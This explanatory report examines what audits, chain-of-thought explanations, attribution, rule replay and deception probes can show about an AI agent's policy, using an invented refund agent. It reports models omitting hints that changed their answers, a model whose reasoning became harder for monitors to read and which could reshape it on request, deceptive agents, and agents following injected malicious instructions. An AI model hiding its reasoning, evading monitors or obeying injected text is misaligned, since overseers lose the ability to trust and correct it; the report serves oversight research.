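# What evaluations and audits can establish about whether an AI agent's policy is adequate

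## What "adequate" means for an agent's policy

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. It may send emails, edit files, query databases or move money. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, identifies agents by four properties instead of proposing a definition. The system must work with little human oversight (autonomy). It must break a high-level objective into its own steps, which in practice means making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions (goal complexity). It must also change things in the world through tools (environmental interaction) and handle under-specified instructions across related tasks (generality).

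An agent can run harmful code itself, whereas a chatbot's code does damage only when somebody runs it. So the companies that deploy agents, along with their customers, auditors and regulators, want to know whether an agent's policy is good enough. They can draw on explanations of decisions, replays of the rules over past decisions, test results, deliberate attacks, trust scores, deployment records and independent audits. Developers publish little of this evidence; Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 systems they examined. What the evidence establishes depends on what "policy" and "good enough" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

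This report uses an invented example throughout, and all the numbers in it are made up. An online retailer runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds and pass requests to a human employee. The retailer's rules allow the agent to refund up to $200 once it has verified the customer's identity. Refunds above $200 need a person's approval first.

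### Two things with the same name

In statistics and reinforcement learning, a policy describes behaviour. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) give the standard definition in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, where a policy π assigns to each situation s a probability distribution over the available actions. The probability of taking action a in situation s is written π(a|s). This is the behavioural policy. Suppose a verified customer reports that a $120 kettle arrived broken and attaches a photograph. The refund agent might issue the refund with probability 0.97, ask for another photograph with probability 0.02 and call a colleague with probability 0.01. These probabilities may be quite different in a slightly different situation.

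These probabilities result from the model, its instructions, the tools it can use and any checks the surrounding software performs, and a change to any of these can change π. If the agent uses a language model, the situation also includes the whole conversation so far, so there are far more situations than anyone could list. Nobody writes the probabilities down, and observers see only samples of the agent's behavior.

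The other meaning of "policy" is the rule set, the written or machine-readable rules an operator sets for what the agent may do. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the letter π, but for a machine-checkable rule, such as one that requires a user's approval before the agent calls a certain tool. The retailer's two sentences about refunds are a rule set. They separate permitted actions from forbidden ones but don't show how often the agent takes either kind.

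Giving a model a rule set doesn't make that rule set its behavioural policy, because an agent can't reliably apply a rule about facts it can't see. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test on 300 risky cases in which the facts that determined whether an action broke the rules were hidden from the model. Violations occurred in 95.3% of cases without the rules in the prompt and in 40.7% (122 cases) with them. The cases were chosen to be hard in this way, so the 40.7% figure doesn't estimate how often deployed agents break rules.

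A model's own account of its rules is no safer a guide. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four frontier models to state their safety rules and compared the answers with the models' behaviour, over 45 categories of harm and 47,496 observations. Models that claimed to refuse a category absolutely often complied with harmful prompts in it. (These were language models answering prompts, not agents with tools.)

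Software can enforce some rules regardless of what the model outputs. If the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $200 that lacks an approval, no such refund can go through, provided there is no other way to send the money. This works only for rules that a machine can check at the moment of action.

### Four claims about an agent

Someone who calls an agent's policy adequate might mean any of the following, in rising order of strength.

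1. The agent followed its rules in a given period. In March, every refund above $200 had a person's approval, and every smaller one followed an identity check.
2. The rules cover the situations that matter and ask for the right thing. $200 is a sensible limit, and the identity check stops impostors.
3. The agent will behave acceptably across its deployment conditions, including next month's customers, products and frauds.
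4. The remaining risk is tolerable. Some wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals will still happen, and the retailer can justify accepting them.

The claims are ordered more by difficulty than by logic, so a later one can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, an agent that once refunded $205 to the right person without approval broke its rules, but its policy may still be adequate. Each claim covers more than the one before it. The first covers a past period, the second adds the situations the rules ought to cover, the third adds behaviour that has not happened yet, and the fourth adds a judgement about which losses are worth accepting.

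The first claim is about conformity, meaning that the agent's actions met a stated set of rules. A policy is adequate if it is good enough for a stated purpose, setting and tolerable level of harm. An agent can conform even if its policy is inadequate. The retailer's rules permit refunds but don't require them, so an agent that refuses every customer conforms but is useless. An agent might also give two refunds of $180 to a fraudster who asks for $360 using a stolen account. Each refund is under the limit, so the agent has conformed unless the limit applies to the combined total.

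Builders of enforcement tools acknowledge the problem. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against executable rules, which give the same answer every time. It adds that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a machine's ability to run the rules does not prove that the policy is complete. *PolicyBank* (2026) says that enforcement frameworks all assume a complete and correct specification, and that where the specification has gaps, they faithfully enforce the flawed version. Better enforcement therefore strengthens the claim that an agent follows its policy, but not the claim that the policy is adequate.

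Engineers have an older pair of terms for nearly the same distinction, verification and validation. In the *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), verification checks that a system meets the specifications its builders worked to, and validation checks that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A software supplier can verify a system against the client's specification without knowing much about the client, but validation requires knowledge of the use case and its context. The definitions are not settled, and in August 2026 NIST was again asking for comments on them in its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

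### Purpose, setting and threshold

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 requests a month and wrongly pays out on one in 1,000, never more than $200 at a time. That costs at most $2,000 a month, which the retailer may well accept in exchange for fast service. Then someone shares wording on a forum that reliably gets the agent to issue a refund, and soon one request in 20 uses it. The loss rises to as much as $100,000 a month. The behavioural policy π(a|s) is the same, but it is no longer adequate because the mix of situations has changed.

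A harm rate depends on both the policy and the setting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate depends on the model and also on how the testers provoke failures, how they score them, which threats they have in mind and how they sample. According to Kaur, a test result carries over to deployment only if the test has enough trials to tell a real difference from noise, its inputs represent those of deployment, and good behaviour on the tested inputs extends to others that differ in wording or form. The third claim in the list above depends on all three conditions, and the forum post makes the second one false overnight.

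The purpose matters because it determines what counts as a failure. An agent that refuses an honest customer fails at its main task if its purpose is to pay people what they are owed, but not if the retailer wants it only to stop fraud. The threshold matters because almost every useful agent fails sometimes, so "acceptable" has to mean some failure rate or some sum of money.

European law has the same structure for the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 9* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text as amended up to July 2026, requires providers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit their intended purpose. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no number. A test can estimate how often the refund agent pays the wrong person, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable and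 answer for that decision.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

No evidence could show "Our agent is safe" to be true or false, because it states no purpose, setting or threshold. It also fails the test in Zhao (2026). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim, which must be obtainable and come from named writers, and the decision rule.

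Zhao adapts the definition from assurance practice. Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner who follows the international standard ISAE 3000 asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained. The worked example starts with a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email". The table shows the rewritten claim beside the same exercise for the refund agent.

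| Element | Email agent (Zhao's example) | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve a permission that names the recipient and the file | Refund rules, version 4: above $200, a person must first approve the order and the amount |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses, 1–31 March 2026 | Refunds above $200 that the agent issued, 1–31 March |
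| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent); permission log (the authorization server); delivery log (the mail gateway) | Agent log (the agent); approval log (the approval system); payment log (the payment processor) |
| Decision rule | One email without a permission contradicts the claim; support requires a match for every email and evidence that none is missing | One refund without an earlier approval contradicts the claim; support requires a match for every refund and evidence that none is missing |

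Fixing all this in advance stops the operator from choosing a convenient month or reading of the rule once the exceptions are known. Who writes the records matters because an agent that records its own approvals is vouching for itself. The decision rule also has to allow for a third outcome, in which the surviving records are not enough to decide either way.

The firm's auditable claim is narrower than its slogan. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a whole batch. Zhao notes that a verdict on a stated policy doesn't by itself decide legal compliance or liability, and that nobody has yet tested the method, since the records in the example are constructed. Rewriting a claim in this form works very well for the first of the four claims, but it can't fully settle the third, because next month's records don't exist yet. The retailer could make an auditable claim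 about a test, such as that version 4 paid out wrongly on at most two of 1,000 simulated requests, but it would still have to infer how the agent would treat real customers, and defend that inference separately.

### Kinds of checking, and how much a result weighs

NIST uses "evaluation" broadly to mean determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one such method, a strictly specified and repeatable measurement.

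"Audit" has at least two meanings in current work. Nian and colleagues use it to mean reconstructing what an agent did from trustworthy evidence, in order to check it against policy and assign responsibility. Li and colleagues define AI auditing as quantifying how well an agent would perform under its intended deployment conditions. An audit of the refund agent's past actions could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from an audit of its expected performance, without either being wrong. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which the agent fails, though NIST says people in AI use the term inconsistently.

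Whatever the method, the useful question about a result is how much it should change anyone's mind. The likelihood ratio answers it. Kaur defines this as the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. For adequacy:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{policy inadequate})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{policy adequate})}, \qquad \text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \Lambda$$

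If someone starts from even odds that the policy is inadequate, a result with a ratio of 0.5 moves them to odds of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. A result with a ratio of 1 is no evidence. A clean conformity record can have a ratio of 1, which is why it doesn't prove adequacy. If the refund agent's only flaw is that its rules ignore split refunds, its record would be just as clean without that flaw.

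The ratio also connects evidence to the threshold for action. In Kaur's version, if deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, no one should deploy a system unless the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes a combined ratio of 0.01 or lower, and seven independent results with a ratio of 0.5 each are enough. The starting odds are a matter of judgement, so careful people may choose different ones.

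### One counterexample

"The agent never refunds more than $200 without approval" is a universal claim, so a single unapproved refund of $250 refutes it, but no single observation is enough to support it. Zhao proves a version of this for audit records. One authenticated action contradicts the claim if a complete log of permissions contains none for that action, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs independent records in which any violation would appear. Suppose the agent's own log for March would be identical whether or not the agent also issued an unapproved $250 refund that it never logged. An auditor who reads only that log has to return the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in one of them. The proof assumes that the independent record-keepers are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them.

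Searches for rare failures have a similar asymmetry. If testers make the agent issue a forbidden refund, and then reproduce the result, they have shown that the failure can happen. If there is a 5% chance that such a finding is spurious, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20 in favour of the failure being possible. When the failure is rare enough, finding nothing leaves the ratio near 1, because a test would probably have found nothing whether or not the failure was possible.

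But most adequacy claims concern rates, and for these the asymmetry weakens and can reverse. One wrongful refund doesn't refute a claim of "fewer than one in 1,000". Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 trials, where a clean result provides about 1.4 times as much evidence as exactly one failure. Even one failure counts in the system's favour, because we would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower.

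## Explanations of individual decisions

Suppose the refund agent has just paid $120 to the customer with the broken kettle, and the retailer wants to know why. The retailer could read the reasons the model wrote down, or work out which parts of the request the decision depended on. It could also fit a short list of rules to the agent's past actions and find the rule that covers this case, or measure the model's internal state when it made the decision.

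These explanations are useful only if they are faithful, meaning that they describe what actually produced the decision. A false explanation can be as plausible as a true one, and careful reading won't reveal the difference. So researchers test faithfulness by experiment, and each type of explanation needs its own test.

### The model's stated reasons

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the kettle, it might read: "The photograph shows a cracked base. The customer passed the identity check. $120 is under the limit, so I'll issue the refund." A chain of thought is easy to collect and anyone can read it, but the decision may not have depended on the considerations it lists, or may also have depended on others.

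Experimenters can test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer by planting an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

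Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints written as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but 35.5% for hints that the model had already chosen the suggested option.

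These percentages depend heavily on how the experimenter measures them. A different classifier, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. So nobody can look up a model's faithfulness rate and apply it to a refund agent.

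The explanation in the email to the kettle's owner is likely to be much weaker evidence than the agent's reasoning log. A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A likelihood ratio measures how much the absence of a factor from an explanation should lower the probability that the factor changed the decision. Suppose the customer had also threatened to post a bad review, and the retailer wonders whether the threat changed the decision, but the chain of thought doesn't mention it. If the agent acknowledged such influences 69.7% of the time, the omission would have a ratio of about 0.30 and would lower a 50% probability that the threat changed the decision to 23%. If the agent acknowledged them 25% of the time, the ratio would be 0.75 and the probability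 would fall to 43%. Both figures assume that the agent never mentions a threat that had no effect. If it sometimes does, the omission is even weaker evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. This seems right, since an account that leaves out one cause may describe the others correctly. The kettle, for example, really did have a cracked base. But the retailer would most like to hear about the threat, so an omission of this kind is serious for an audit even if the rest of the account is true.

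A weaker requirement may be enough for oversight. OpenAI measures monitorability, which is whether an observer can work out what a model did from its chain of thought. In the tests reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model acts as the monitor. It sees Astra's reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question whose true answer the testers know. Some tests add a hint and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. Others ask which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score depends on how often the monitor detects a behavior that occurred and how often it correctly reports that one didn't.

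Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, which is good evidence that chains of thought are informative. But at most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, sometimes nearly empty ones, and it mostly disappeared when the chains were long. It persisted in two sets of tests, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of the change.

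Astra can also shape its reasoning on request. When told to write its chain of thought in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals, it complied in 60.9% of cases between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. The same document reports that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so a model's behaviour can apparently improve while its explanations get worse.

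### Attribution to parts of the input

Attribution doesn't rely on the model's own account. It gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the decision. The simplest method removes one part i from the situation s and measures the change:

$$c_i = \pi(\text{refund} \mid s) - \pi(\text{refund} \mid s \text{ without } i)$$

The agent refunds the kettle with probability 0.97 when it has the photograph. If the probability falls to 0.41 without the photograph, the photograph gets a score of 0.56. If removing the customer's greeting changes nothing, the greeting gets a score of zero.

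The method fails when either of two parts would be enough to support the decision. Suppose the courier had also reported damage. Removing only the photograph leaves the probability at 0.97, and so does removing only the courier's report, so both score zero even though the decision depended on them. Some methods address this by averaging over many combinations of removed parts. Their scores still depend on how a part is removed, since a blank image, a picture of an intact kettle and no attachment are different requests.

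Experimenters can check an attribution by changing the supposedly important part, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the decision changes. Young's hint experiment begins with this kind of comparison. Adding a hint moved the answer to the hinted option in 20.2% to 44.6% of runs, depending on the model, which shows the hint's influence regardless of what the model wrote about it.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports a cleaner case, a game between two neural networks. The sender receives a private label and sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action from the message alone. Over 600,000 decisions, the receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message, 50.3% with a shuffled one and 50% with none, so its choices clearly depended on the message. Liu had earlier tried two statistical analyses that produced impressive but meaningless numbers. One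 was circular because the receiver read the first symbol directly.

In that game the message was the only useful input, but a refund agent reads a whole conversation, looks up an order and calls several tools before it pays. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) says that methods built to explain single predictions mostly cover isolated steps and miss the process as a whole. Attribution might show that the payment depended on a line reading "damage confirmed", when the mistake came three steps earlier, in the tool call that produced the line.

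Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for human overseers to interpret a system's output correctly, but sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. A saliency map, which displays attribution scores as a heat map over the input, could satisfy a permissive reading of the article, but they argue that it would still give no grounds for a strong claim about the model. Liu adds that such maps don't certify behaviour in situations the agent hasn't met.

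### Rules fitted to the agent's behaviour

An analyst can also summarise many decisions in a single rule. From the refund agent's log, the analyst might extract the rule "refund requests under $200 from verified customers who attach a photograph". This rule only describes the agent's past behaviour, even though it looks like a line from the retailer's rule set.

Extracted rules are faithful to the extent that they cover the agent's decisions and predict them correctly. Liu measured both for eight networks trained on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Liu divided each of the four measurements the networks receive into four ranges, giving 256 possible conditions. A condition and an action became a rule if the network took that action in that condition at least eight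 times and at least 70% of the time. On new episodes, the rules covered about 48% of steps on average and matched the network's action on about 89% of those.

Liu then asked whether networks with similar rules behave alike. The overlap between two lists, measured as the number of shared rules divided by the number of distinct rules across both, averaged 0.56 over all pairs. One pair had an overlap of 0.58, and its two lists agreed on all 77 conditions they had in common. But on 10,000 new states, those two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, and always guessing the more common action would give 51.3%.

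Liu offers two possible reasons. The ranges may be too coarse, so that two networks share a rule about a condition and still disagree on most of the states inside it. The networks also reacted lopsidedly to states the other had visited, and one of them pushed in one direction in 4,994 of 5,000 such states. A third possible reason is that the rules came from training, when the networks still chose actions partly at random, whereas a finished network always takes its top choice. On a harder task, Liu found that this mismatch badly damaged a policy assembled from extracted rules, whose average score rose from −443 to −142 once the rules came from top choices. These are toy problems and a single comparison of behaviour, so the 51.4% isn't a general estimate. But it does show that a retailer can't approve a new version of its agent just because the extracted rules look much like the old ones.

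Liu argues more broadly that people treat "auditability" as one property when it covers several, and that they mistake a good result on one for a good result on another. The study therefore separates five kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | For the kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Trace fidelity | The record matches what ran | The log shows the steps the agent really took |
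| Policy description | A finite list of rules summarises the actions | "Verified, photograph, under $200: refund" fits most past cases |
| Behavioural agreement | Two policies act alike in fresh situations | The old and new versions treat 1,000 new requests the same way |
| Provenance | Which rule and which source produced a decision | If the agent works by looking up rules, the log identifies the one it used |
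| Causal explanation | Why the agent made the decision | Without the photograph, it would have asked for one |

In the CartPole results, more than 1.1 million recorded steps replayed exactly, which is perfect trace fidelity, yet the two networks agreed at about the rate of chance. Replaying the steps confirmed the record but couldn't show that the recorder was trustworthy or why a network pushed the cart left.

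Extracted rules can support a stronger claim if the operator runs them in place of the network. Liu cites VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Its developers formally verified the resulting trees on several control tasks. Such a proof covers the deployed system only if the tree, rather than the network, makes the decisions. A tree that could read customers' free-text complaints would also be much harder to build than one that balances a pole.

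### Probes of internal states

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off those numbers, such as whether the model is being deceptive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes one of the simplest designs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) takes the average activations μ over deceptive examples and over honest ones, and uses the difference between them as a direction. A new activation h gets the score

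$$\text{score}(h) = (\mu_{\text{deceptive}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}) \cdot h$$

and the probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers test it on labelled examples that they kept out of training. They often report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive runs, because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a monitor has to use a strict one that keeps false alarms rare. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, and caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, reports a similar AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification,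 but its probe caught only 56.8% of deceptive runs at a threshold with a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%.

Suppose the probe performed as it did in *AgentDecept* on the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests, and the agent deceived someone in 50 of them. At the 2% false-positive threshold, the probe would catch about 28 of the 50 and raise 199 false alarms. At 1%, it would catch nine and raise about 100. The absence of a flag would also be weak evidence that a particular response was honest. At the 1% threshold, a deceptive response would be about 0.82 times as likely as an honest one to go unflagged (0.811/0.99). This likelihood ratio would fall to 0.05 if the probe caught 95% of deceptive responses, so the probe's usefulness depends heavily on which of the two results carries over to the retailer's agent.

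It is also somewhat unclear what these probes detect. The probes in *AgentDecept* read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while it processed transcripts of Gemini. They show that the transcripts contain detectable signs of falsification, but not what happened inside Gemini. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes responded to deceptive instructions whether or not the deception succeeded. Probes trained only on neutral text learned shortcuts and failed after trivial changes to the wording, though adding examples in four writing styles improved their performance on new styles.

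In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of instructions used to train a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which types of deception worry them and build probes for those.

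Probes might catch what a chain of thought leaves out. *Telling FIBS* (2026) claims that they can detect deception the model never puts into words. It also notes that comparisons with text-only monitors have given mixed results, and that probes failed in one study of models with hidden goals. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. All of this requires access to the model's internals, which Seth and Sankarapu say independent evaluators generally lack. A retailer that rents its model over the internet is unlikely to have such access either.

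### What one refund can show about the policy

Suppose the retailer had none of these difficulties and knew for certain that the agent refunded the kettle because the photograph showed a cracked base. Two agents could both have paid for exactly this reason, yet if someone requests three $180 refunds from one account within an hour, the first calls a colleague and the second pays all three. The true explanation of the kettle refund is the same for both agents, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the retailer can't use it to tell which agent it has.

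More formally, adequacy depends on something like the expected loss over all the situations the agent will meet:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_s P(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, L(s,a)$$

Here P(s) is how often situation s comes up, and L(s,a) is the harm from taking action a in it. An explanation of the kettle refund covers only one situation. An agent that paid because of the crack may well pay for the next cracked kettle too, but that is a prediction about other requests. The explanation doesn't show how far the reason extends or what would override it.

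A faithful explanation can also reveal a bad reason. Suppose the agent's chain of thought about the customer who threatened a bad review reads, "A one-star review would cost us more than $120, so I'll refund," and attribution supports this explanation. Removing the threat lowers the probability of a refund from 0.97 to 0.30, while removing the photograph lowers it only to 0.95. The kettle really was broken, the customer had passed the identity check, and the amount was under the limit. The agent followed every rule and paid the right person, but its reason would apply equally to a customer whose kettle was fine.

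This case also shows why explanations are worth collecting. The refund would have passed a test of outcomes alone, but the explanation points to a bad reason for granting it and suggests what to test next. The retailer can write 200 refund requests with no evidence of damage and send each one twice, once with a threat and once without. If the agent pays 6 of the 200 without the threat and 58 with it, the retailer has measured the weakness, and that result would stand even if the original explanation turned out to be wrong.

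The retailer can then estimate the monthly cost. If 100 customers a month make threats without evidence of damage, the increase from 3% to 29% would lead to about 26 extra wrongful refunds, costing at most $5,200. This estimate depends on the count of threats as well as the test.

The method depends on someone first discovering the bad reason. In Young's experiment, about 30% of the chains of thought did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. If the agent's reasoning had mentioned only the crack, and nobody had thought to run the attribution without the threat, the retailer would probably have used its 200 requests on photographs.

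## Replaying configured rules over recorded decisions

A computer can check every refund in the log against the retailer's written rules. This is much faster than explaining the refunds one at a time, which would take years. Auditors call this check replay. It reruns the rules but not the language model, so it tests whether past decisions followed the rules and doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

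### Recomputing a decision

Suppose the retailer places a policy engine, a program that applies the rules, between the agent and the payment system. The agent sends a request and the engine decides whether to pay. Replay then takes four steps.

1. The engine turns the request into an input x with fixed fields. For the broken kettle, x is: amount $120, identity verified, no approval.
2. It applies the current version v of the rules, here version 4, and returns a decision $d = f_v(x)$, here "allow".
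3. It writes x, v and d to a log.
4. Later, an auditor loads version 4 again, computes $f_v(x)$ from the logged x, and compares the answer with the logged d.

Replaying rules over recorded decisions works only if the engine always gives the same answer to the same input. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes an engine with this property. It denies a request if any matching rule forbids it, regardless of the other rules. Otherwise, it sends the request to a person if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule covers the request. It allows all other requests. A language model can propose actions but has no part in the decision, because its answers may vary from run to run.

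Given the same request, rule version, evidence checks and evaluation time, the engine reaches the same decision for the same reasons. The evaluation time is easy to forget. If a refund relied on an approval that was valid in March and expired in May, an auditor who replays it in June with June's date will get a mismatch, although nobody did anything wrong.

A mismatch may mean that someone changed the log, that the engine ran a different version of the rules, or that it used information it didn't record. A match proves only that the logged decision follows from applying version 4 of the rules to the logged input.

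### A $500 refund in three payments

Suppose a thief has taken over a customer's account and asks the agent for $500. The agent pays it in three parts on the same order, and the engine applies the $200 limit to each payment separately.

| Time | Amount | Identity verified | Approval | Logged decision | Replayed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | $180 | Yes | None | Allow | Allow |
| 10:09 | $180 | Yes | None | Allow | Allow |
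| 10:15 | $140 | Yes | None | Allow | Allow |

Every decision matches, and the retailer has paid out $500 without a person's approval. The match leaves four questions open:

- Was the input true? The log has "identity verified" because the thief knew the customer's password. Replay reads the same "yes" and reaches the same answer.
- Did every action pass through the engine? If the agent can also issue store credit through an older tool that bypasses the engine, those payments never enter the log, and there is nothing to replay.
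- Were the rules right? Version 4 has no running total, so it permits exactly what the retailer wanted to prevent.
- What would have followed a different decision? If the engine had held the second payment, the thief might have given up or moved to another account. The log contains only what happened after "allow".

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested whether repeatable decisions are also right. On 60,000 synthetic cases, their engine chose the correct decision 98.9% of the time and never wrongly allowed an action. But the answer key for those cases encodes the same evidence and review requirements that the engine enforces, so good agreement was likely. They also wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labeled these independently, without seeing any system's predictions, and agreed on all 150.

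The engine agreed with both people on only 120 scenarios. In the other 30, it sent a request to review that both people would have allowed. Replay would reproduce all 30 of those decisions. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that judged the same scenarios without an engine, agreed with the people on 146. Neither system wrongly allowed anything, so the engine's errors would have taken up staff time and delayed requests. The retailer may find that acceptable, but a 100% match rate wouldn't show that these unnecessary reviews were happening.

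### Running new rules over old requests

An auditor can also keep the logged inputs and change the rules. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites products from Styra and Permit.io that rerun past authorization decisions against a modified policy. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call the result a decision diff, a list of the cases that the new rules would newly allow, review or deny. An operator can inspect the diff before switching on the new rules.

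Suppose the retailer drafts version 5, which adds up all refunds on the same order within a week. The three payments now have running totals of $180, $360 and $500, so version 5 allows the first and sends the other two to a person. Suppose it would also have sent another 60 of March's 10,000 requests to a person, and staff find that 48 of those came from honest customers returning several items. The retailer learns this before the new rule makes any customer wait. But replay only compares rules that people have already written and doesn't search for gaps in them, so someone had to think of split refunds first.

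The retailer can't count the $320 in the second and third payments as money that version 5 would have saved. If the engine had held the second payment, the later events in the log might not have happened. The running total used in the third decision would also have been $320 instead of $500 if nobody had approved the second payment. Estimating a new policy's value from old logs requires statistical methods with their own assumptions.

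Each decision must also be judged by the version of the rules in force when it was made. The March payments conformed to version 4, so a later version doesn't make them violations. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed the part of their engine that tracks which version applied when, its accuracy on the synthetic cases fell from 98.9% to 91.6%, and it wrongly allowed 6.7% of all cases.

A new rule may also need a field that nobody recorded. Version 5 needs the order number, so no one can compute its result from a log that contains only amounts, identity checks and approvals. Nian and colleagues state as a formal proposition that a rule's result is undecidable if none of the relevant entries contains a field the rule requires, however many events the log holds. A retailer that discovers split refunds in June may therefore be unable to check its March records for them.

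### Holding the agent's request fixed

A third form of replay, paired replay, measures how much enforcement contributes to reducing harm. It takes one request from the model, freezes it, and submits the identical request under both loose and strict permissions. If the agent instead ran once under each set of permissions, a difference in harm could come from the model's varying choices, since it may request a deletion in one run and a harmless read in the next.

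Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, replayed recorded decisions from five small open models across 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. In each scenario, the model read content containing a malicious instruction and then chose its next action. The testbed recorded that choice and replayed it unchanged under four conditions, resetting the environment before each replay. One condition gave the agent broad permissions, and the other three used different technical means to limit it to the actions and resources its task needed.

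The models requested actions outside their task 2,054 times in nearly 6,400 decisions. Under broad permissions, 1,649 of those requests went through, and the rate of harmful execution ranged from 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under each of the three limited conditions, that rate was zero, and the limits never blocked a request that the task permitted.

The requests were identical, so the difference must come from enforcement. The models were as easily fooled under strict permissions, but their bad requests failed. About 400 of those requests also failed under broad permissions, so a simple count of blocked attacks would have overstated the effect of the strict permissions. The zero result also depends on the permissions, which the researcher wrote by hand for each task. A retailer whose permissions were too broad would get a worse result from the same enforcement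 system.

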